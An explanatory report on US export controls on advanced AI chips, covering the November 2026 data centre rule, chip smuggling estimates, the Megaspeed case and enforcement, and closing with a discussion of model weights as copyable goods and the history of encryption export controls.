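A licence requirement based only on destination is easy to avoid, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy chips there. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) therefore introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to any country "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on list D:5. The Bureau issued further guidance on foreign subsidiaries in May 2026.

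Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out in 2024 that BIS had not explained how to decide where a company has its headquarters under this control. That matters for a company with Chinese founders, a holding company in the Cayman Islands and its main office in Singapore. BIS had also not said whether it would restrict cloud access.

In November 2026 BIS surprised many companies with its position on cloud access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS holds that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered more than direct deliveries, so exporters also needed a licence if a covered company was the real purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Companies that shipped chips for such arrangements without a licence since 2023 would therefore have broken the law, and BIS says they should disclose this voluntarily.

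The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The criticism seems reasonable, since a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice about rented computing capacity could argue that it had no fair warning. Disclosure is also risky, because the company would be reporting itself for conduct that a court might find lawful. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

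### The data centre rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main new provision, section 744.24, applies to advanced chips and servers that contain them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). As under the 2023 control, covered companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The National Law Review counts 22 D:5 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, while Katten counts 24.

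TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be enough. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

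A covered company that stayed below the threshold could train a useful model, or run existing models for many users, but it would struggle to compete with the largest developers. By a rough calculation, 757 H100s running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is around a tenth of outside estimates for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

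The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting half the chips in another building and running them all as one system. It can avoid having the sites counted together by actually separating them, but separate sites are less useful for one large training run, so the rule would still achieve part of what BIS wants.

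The rule also covers indirect customers. If a company from outside the D:5 countries rents the chips, its use counts towards the threshold when it trains or helps to train a model for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. The last condition is very broad. For example, a Japanese software company that sells a chatbot to a Chinese retailer provides a model to a D:5 company, and it is unclear how much of the Japanese company's rented capacity would then count.

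The rule adds new licence requirements for certain destinations too. The main cases now look like this:

| Where the chips go | Is a licence needed? | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| A D:5 country, or a company based in one | Yes | It normally refuses, but considers some weaker chips for China and Macau individually |
| A foreign data centre that gives covered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | It considers each case |
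| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States | It considers each case, including how well the country enforces its own controls |
| The United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has already approved the recipient and all the users | It normally approves |
| A data centre in the United States | No, because nothing leaves the country | Does not apply |

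Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries with a destination-based licence requirement at about 45, up from about 40. A supplier that relies on the exemption for American companies in the five new countries must report the parties, product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP) each month. The data centre control still applies to these shipments. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a destination licence, unless its supplier knows that the company will rent too many of them to a Chinese customer.

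The National Law Review points out that section 744.24 does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre inside the United States (last row of the table). This is odd because the customer gets the same computing power wherever the data centre is, though US authorities can at least inspect a domestic one and subpoena its records.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, the details must be reported to BIS, and the system must not generate new content. Online shops and social media companies may benefit. But the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so the exemption depends on the operator noticing a change in use. The exemption may also last only 90 days. Katten note that, according to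 the introduction to the rule, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after that, which conflicts with the exemption itself.

Data centres that already serve covered companies above the threshold must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then isn't enough, and BIS has not explained what happens to an operator whose application is still pending. No licence exceptions are available unless BIS creates one.

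Chinese companies could also design their own AI chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. BIS presumes that certain logic chips made with advanced production processes are controlled data centre chips unless the factory or packaging company shows otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to do this when the designer or its parent company is in China or certain other countries. Factories also need a licence to ship controlled chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". The rule is aimed at China but also restricts companies in Israel, a close American partner. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

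### A worked example

Suppose a company in Shenzhen has a subsidiary in Singapore that rents 700 H100s from a data centre in Osaka. The subsidiary counts as a covered company because its parent is in China. The chips total 700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold. Japan is not one of the countries with a destination requirement, so the operator appears to need no licence.

The subsidiary then asks for another 100 H100s at the operator's site in Tokyo. The two sites share workloads, so they are linked, and the total rises to 12,665,600 TPP. The operator now needs a licence before it provides the extra chips, although it bought them lawfully and they will stay in the same racks. A server maker that knows about the plan also needs a licence before it sends the operator any more covered equipment.

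Small changes to the facts would change the result:

- If the Tokyo site were completely separate, the operator would stay below the threshold at both sites.
- If the chips were B200s at 36,000 TPP each, the first 700 would already come to 25,200,000 TPP.
- If two unrelated Chinese companies rented 400 H100s each, the answer would be uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not clearly say whether an operator must add separate covered customers together.
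- If the Osaka data centre had only 1,000 H100s, the subsidiary would be using 70% of them. A supplier that knew this would need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control, even though 700 chips are below the new threshold.

The last case shows that an operator cannot rely on the threshold alone. This data centre would need at least 1,400 chips for 700 to be no more than half of its capacity.

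### Suppliers and data centres as checkers

BIS does not have the staff to find out who rents each foreign server, so the rule requires companies to ask. An exporter is expected to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly, because BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

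If a data centre cannot or will not answer an exporter's questions, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. Without this presumption, exporters could reduce their legal risk by knowing less. An exporter that ships without resolving the problem may face fines of up to twice the value of the deal, and individuals can go to prison for wilful violations.

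The exporter must also tell the buyer that switching to the forbidden use later will need BIS's permission. The buyer then cannot plausibly claim ignorance, and it becomes responsible for monitoring its own customers. BIS had already set a similar condition in January 2026 for certain chips sent to China, requiring recipients to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

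This makes the rule a form of enforced self-regulation. At least one supplier, Nvidia, acted before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia's condition is close to the 50% test in BIS's reading of the 2023 control, but meeting it does not ensure compliance with the new threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, more than six times what the rule allows without a licence.

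The system is probably good at catching careless companies and those that want to follow the law. A data centre with nothing to hide will collect ownership records because it needs its next shipment of chips. The system is much weaker against deliberate fraud. The exporter sees documents prepared by the data centre, which in turn sees documents prepared by its customer. If the customer's owners use a nominee, everyone in the chain can have complete records that name the wrong owner.

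### Doubts about BIS's authority

Some lawyers question whether BIS may regulate rented computing power at all. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported a bill to give it power over cloud access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Regulating cloud access without that law invites the argument that BIS never had the power to do so.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that it is regulating hardware, including later changes in how a data centre uses it. This argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS has long been able to restrict exports based on how the buyer will use them. It is harder to defend for chips that a foreign company bought years ago and has not moved or sold.

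A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal rules, and a company that depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for licences has good reason not to sue. The rule may also have strong support within the government. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

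### Allies that lack the power or the will

The United States can apply its export rules to a data centre in Osaka, but it cannot search the building without Japan's agreement. Its allies' own export laws are often narrower. The European Union's export regulation, for example, covers listed goods and goods for military use in embargoed countries, but has no general control based on where a customer's parent company is headquartered. An ally may therefore be unable to punish conduct that BIS considers a serious violation.

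Allies may also not want to help BIS investigate Chinese companies. Data centres bring investment to Malaysia and Singapore, and these companies are valuable tenants. A government that helped would be giving up business for the sake of another country's security policy.

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has since said data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Singapore was reviewing the US rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

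The Malaysian disclosures could be particularly useful because BIS could not collect these figures on chip imports and power use by itself. A data centre that reported 5,000 imported chips but used only enough power for 1,000 would need to explain the discrepancy.

BIS can also enforce its rules without much help from foreign governments, because it can cut off the supply of chips. The threat to tighten licensing for countries that tolerate evasion gives their governments a reason to cooperate. But it also makes clear that their access to AI chips depends on decisions in Washington, which makes a Chinese supplier more attractive. Rewards may cause less resentment. For example, in its December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines, BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, which left those governments to apply their own controls.

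### Laws that forbid companies to comply

A blocking law forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. European governments used such measures in 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies with American technology, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour their contracts. A Dutch court ordered Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union. It held that Sensor was a Dutch company and that the sale would have no direct effect in the United States. The United States withdrew the restrictions that November.

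Later blocking laws have been less effective. An EU regulation of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and the EU extended it in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market. In 2021 the EU's highest court accepted that a company might be excused from obeying the regulation if doing so would cause it disproportionate losses.

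The pipeline case was unusual because several major allies opposed the United States together. Nothing similar has happened over AI chips, and the EU's blocking regulation does not list the chip rules.

Chinese rules from January 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' dealings with other countries. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021, Chinese companies can also sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate US rules, the ministry said that anyone who implemented or helped to implement the American measures could be breaking that law.

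A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore face a lawsuit in China for ending a Chinese customer's contract, and US penalties for continuing it. If the operator has no business or property in China, it will almost certainly obey the United States. A company such as Nvidia, with staff and customers in China, has a harder choice, although it cannot stay in business if it defies BIS. Contract clauses that let an operator suspend service when a licence is required would reduce the risk, but a Chinese court might not accept them.

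### China copies the method

China has adopted much of the American approach for goods whose supply it dominates. Its Export Control Law of 2020 allows it to pursue people abroad who break its rules. Regulations on dual-use goods, in force since December 2024, allow the commerce ministry to control foreign-made products that contain Chinese materials or were made with Chinese technology. That month the ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and said it would hold people in other countries liable for passing these metals on to American buyers.

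In October 2025 the ministry used this approach for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chipmaking machines and many weapons. The resemblance to US law was close:

- Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold for foreign-made goods is 25%.
- They would also need one for certain products made with Chinese rare earth technology, as under the foreign direct product rule.
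- The ministry would generally refuse exports to companies on its restricted lists and to subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares.
- It would decide individually on exports for making advanced chips, or for developing AI with possible military uses.

China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States, before most of the provisions on foreign-made goods had taken effect. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, and a separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November. Unless China extended the first suspension, the rare earth rules would return nine days before the American data centre rule took effect. China did not suspend its general power to control foreign-made goods, so it could issue similar rules for other materials at short notice.

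The American rules gave China a ready model for export laws that apply abroad, and they make it difficult for the United States to argue that such laws are illegitimate in principle. China might have used its control of rare earths even without that model, since it had restricted shipments to Japan in 2010, long before the chip controls. The burden falls largely on companies in other countries. A Taiwanese server maker could need permission from Washington because of the chips in its product and from Beijing because of the magnets in its hard drives, and either government could refuse because of who the customer is.

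## What these instruments have achieved for AI chips

Despite the US export controls, Chinese companies have obtained a great deal of computing power from American-designed chips. Smugglers took some of these chips into China, and US officials approved the sale of others. Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries, a practice that BIS did little to restrict before November 2026.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

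The most detailed estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so one B200, a faster chip, counts as more than two. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

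Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made one estimate of smuggling from the supply side and another from the buyers' side.

For the first, it listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. They total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of which come from two cases. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro (141,000). The other rests on press reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (111,000). Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges against him, and US authorities had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

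Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for false reports and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected, with a median of 25%, although a note on the same page gives the range as 10% to 60%. The median draws on evidence that investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud.

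Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share that the alleged diversion is assumed to represent. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion reached China. If that was 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000, but if it was 10%, the total is 1.5 million.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, while another described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI therefore used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller and estimated a total of 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

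Combining the two estimates narrows the range, but this is fully justified only if their errors are unrelated. Both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the published range.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. One source of evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is close to CNAS's figure, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

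Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion is worth roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

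### What Chinese companies obtained with permission

Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip it had slowed down to comply with US rules. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The following winter, the United States agreed in principle to allow sales of much more powerful chips. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then set out case-by-case review of license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

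The House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on AI chip sales to China in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on a Pentagon list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military.

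Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that none had been sold as of late February. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that no H200s had been delivered by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described shipments in July as very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the committee's documents still listed several large orders as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

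Rented chips are harder to count. The news site MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Renting to Chinese customers was not in itself illegal, although BIS now says some of the larger arrangements needed a licence all along.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also bought chips outright. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that BIS left it unclear for a year whether such sales needed a licence. BIS guidance in May 2026 stated that they did, but let the buyers keep using the chips for the time being. Nobody knows how many chips were involved.

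| Route | Best available figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | A model's estimate, based mostly on allegations |
| Sales of the H20 | About 220,000 H100-equivalents before April 2025 | Lawful imports |
| Licensed sales of faster chips | 879,000 chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | Approvals, with few known deliveries |
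| Rental outside China | No reliable total | Chips that Chinese companies use but don't possess |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because smuggling measures how well the United States enforces its rules, while licensed sales depend on what it chooses to permit. If the United States licensed every chip that China wanted, smuggling would fall to almost nothing even if enforcement did not improve. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have supplied more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

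Rented chips need a separate count because an operator can still cut off the customer. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia may be there now, running a Chinese customer's work, or someone may have taken it to China, and a total that included both possibilities would count it twice.

### Megaspeed, from the first inquiry to the blacklist

Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more. It denies diverting any of them.

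The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments released on 16 November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, for reasons the departments did not give.

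Singapore had been running its own investigation since February 2025. According to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026), Singapore's government learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, the day of the BIS inspection. It then asked for American help getting information from Supermicro and repeated the request several times from September, but says it received little in response.

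In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the Megaspeed case and told them Kessler had authorised the contact. They refused to meet him. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which relays a New York Times report, finds no evidence that Kessler ordered the investigators to share information or change their findings. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation.

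Megaspeed may have kept receiving chips. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* cites Malaysian trade records from November 2025 that show imports of at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors, worth about $787 million. The shipments could have come from a server maker or from orders placed before June, so they do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban.

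BIS finally added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that lawmakers and the Treasury secretary had criticised the delay, and that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. One of the six was a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips.

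The listing may add less than it appears to. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the former US official Chris McGuire argues that the listing will barely affect chips made in Taiwan because BIS did not apply a special version of the foreign direct product rule. His argument is stronger for less powerful chips but seems wrong for the most advanced ones, because the general rule already covers those worldwide and the listing means BIS will normally refuse a licence.

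Nvidia refused to supply Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, and its refusal did not publicly warn other suppliers. Epoch AI mentions reports that Megaspeed also bought through a server maker. A chip designer's refusal therefore works only if the companies that buy its chips also refuse to supply the same customer.

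The government had less excuse for waiting to list the companies. A criminal conviction requires proof that someone broke the law, whereas BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The unexplained chip count could arguably have met that lower standard a year earlier. Prosecutors may have feared that a listing would alert suspects, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation at least since the inspection.

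Nvidia was the main source of information about where the chips were, but as the seller it had an obvious interest in finding that a large customer had done nothing wrong. It told US officials that its inspections had found the hardware in place. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's count of about 86,000 processors with trade records and found a gap of 50,000, because Nvidia had left out chips sold through partners. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there.

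Four unnamed former and current officials told CBS News that Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had obstructed investigations (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). One said 50 or 60 cases involving Nvidia chips collapsed after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations against him "completely false". If the sources are right, Nvidia influenced the agency that was supposed to check its customers, which is a more serious problem than a supplier's reluctance to lose a sale.

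Singapore's part in the case shows how local law can help even when a government will not enforce foreign export controls. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* quotes Singapore's prime minister saying "we do not enforce America's export controls". But lying to a supplier about where servers will go can be fraud in Singapore, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. By July 2026, prosecutors had charged four people and four companies in server cases on this basis. Suppliers can rely more on a buyer's written promise about the final destination if breaking it is a crime where the buyer does business.

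Police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of such an offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive. Their investigation of the company and six other people was still open in November.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the other prosecutions

On 8 December 2025, the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Houston. The businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to court documents, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also announced charges against two other businessmen.

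Hsu's guilty plea is stronger evidence of smuggling than a reporter's interview with an anonymous broker, but it covers less than 1% of the diversion in Epoch AI's list of cases. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China.

The case also shows the limits of payment controls. Banks carried more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to Hsu and his company before investigators could use the transfers as evidence.

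By coincidence, Trump announced the new H200 policy on the same day. Selling the chip without a licence remained a crime, but the policy made it easier for defendants to argue that the harm was slight.

By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars in total. These cases can deter people who live in or travel to the United States, but they do much less to deter buyers in China, where trading in chips under US export controls is not illegal.

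### BIS's penalties and staff

BIS has imposed larger penalties than it used to, but mostly for goods other than AI chips. Peters (2026), then the official in charge of export enforcement, gave Congress the main examples in February 2026 in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence was penalized over design technology. Peters's examples for AI chips were criminal cases in Texas and Florida.

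The total is also easy to misread because 2024 was an unusually weak year. Kessler (2026) told Congress that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In 2023, a single settlement with Seagate, a disk-drive maker, had brought in $300 million.

Peters told the hearing that the maximum fine, normally twice the value of the illegal deal, was too low to deter offenders. The smuggling estimates support him. Controlled chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, which leaves smugglers a margin of 50% to 100% before expenses. If a smuggler had a one in four chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine would be half the value of the goods, about the same as the smaller margin.

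The real chance of a fine is probably lower, because Epoch AI's detection rate includes cases that only journalists found. Prison and the seizure of goods also deter people within reach of US courts. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports that Peters suggested fines should start at four times the value of the deal. At the same odds, the expected fine would match the larger margin.

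Higher fines will achieve little if nobody notices the violations. In June 2025, Kessler planned to increase the number of BIS officers stationed overseas from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Eight months later there were 11, as the senior Democrat on the subcommittee pointed out in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026). By then Congress had raised the bureau's budget by 23%, but Kamlager-Dove complained that BIS had gutted the office that worked with foreign governments and stopped training foreign investigators.

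Export enforcement received $87 million in the 2025 financial year and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Peters cited this as a reason to increase its funding. The figures do not measure how much smuggling was prevented, and a bureau that wants to cover its costs may pursue large companies rather than shell companies that can't pay.

### Do the controls make a difference?

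People who think the controls are futile can point to how quickly smuggling grew. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The Supermicro indictment alleges that B200s were on their way to China by April 2025, within months of their release. *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (Huizenga, 2026), from the February hearing, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

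Supporters of the controls read some of the same evidence differently. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that the controls were "highly effective" and had forced China into "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". A buyer who pays up to twice the normal price gets fewer chips for the same money. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge shortages of computing power. American developers complain of shortages too, which weakens this evidence.

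Companies applied for licences to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in the whole of 2025 is 280,000. Some companies may have inflated their applications because they expected cuts, but even a third of that demand would far exceed what smugglers have supplied. The controls have therefore probably reduced the number of chips in China by a lot, although they have not kept the newest ones out. The effect on Chinese developers is smaller than this reduction suggests, because companies that could not buy chips could rent them abroad.

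Chinese chipmakers had not replaced Nvidia by 2026, though the remaining objection is that scarcity will help them do so. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s that year, about 1% to 2% of American output. If a B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s, that is at most 370,000 H100-equivalents, less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025. Some of the shortage also results from China's own policy. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again.

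## Why goods that can be copied are harder to control

Even leaky controls can limit how many AI chips get through, because for each new buyer a smuggler has to find another chip, pay for it and get it past customs. But someone who obtains a file of model weights can supply every later buyer by copying it.

### What makes a good copyable

A good is copyable here if the seller still has it after the sale, another copy costs almost nothing, and anyone who receives a copy can make more. The last property means that every customer could become a supplier. Model weights, films and computer programs have all three properties, while kidneys and chips have none.

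Seizure is also less effective against goods that can be copied. Seizing a smuggled server takes it away from the buyer, but police who seize a drive containing a stolen file cannot be sure that the thief has no other copy.

Whether a good is secret depends on who currently has it, not on how easily it can be copied. A chip factory's production methods are secret but hard to copy, since much of the knowledge lies in its engineers' experience. A hit song is easy to copy but not secret. Closed weights are both secret and easy to copy, so a single leak may be permanent.

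Portability is different too. A courier can carry millions of dollars' worth of diamonds in a pocket, but the seller no longer has them.

### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose exporters sell 100,000 chips and smugglers divert 1% of them. The smugglers' customers gain 1,000 chips. If better enforcement cuts diversion to 0.1%, they gain only 100.

Suppose that *n* organisations hold the same file, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that none of them leaks it in a given year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

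| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

On average, 1% of holders leak the file each year, the same rate as for the chips. But one leak can supply everyone who wants the file.

The 1% figure is illustrative, and real leaks are unlikely to be independent. If all the holders use the same security software, one flaw could expose many of them at once. Leaks would then come in clusters, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than the table shows. Thieves also look for the weakest holder. If one of five holders had a 20% chance of leaking the file and the others 1%, the combined chance would be about 23%. The formula also leaves out what happens after the first leak. A thief who publishes the file ends any control over it, whereas a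 government that steals it may keep it to itself.

Even large models are small enough to move quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release as open weights in July 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, a common compressed format, the file is 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in about 19 minutes.

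The size does help a defender somewhat. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from its storage servers to 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take 13 days, which would leave time to notice it. The limit helps only until the first copy gets out, because the thief's own servers have no such limit.

### US controls on encryption software

The United States spent much of the 1990s trying to control encryption software, a copyable good that scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. US law classed nearly all of it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that exporters needed a separate licence for each product and customer. Approval could take months, and manufacturers that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a licence even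 if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere.

The main limit was on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 times harder to break than a 40-bit one. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The government raised the limit in steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes in detail.

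| Date | What companies could export fairly freely | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with keys up to 40 bits | They used approved methods of encryption |
| December 1996 | Products with keys up to 56 bits | The maker promised to develop products whose messages officials could unlock |
| 1998 | Products with keys up to 56 bits | The government reviewed the product once |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length, for customers other than governments | The government reviewed most products once |

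The promise required in 1996 reflected a wider aim of giving officials access to encrypted messages. In 1993 the government had proposed Clipper, an 80-bit encryption standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few people adopted it. By 1998, when companies could export 56-bit products without the promise, customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

### A program that left the country as a book

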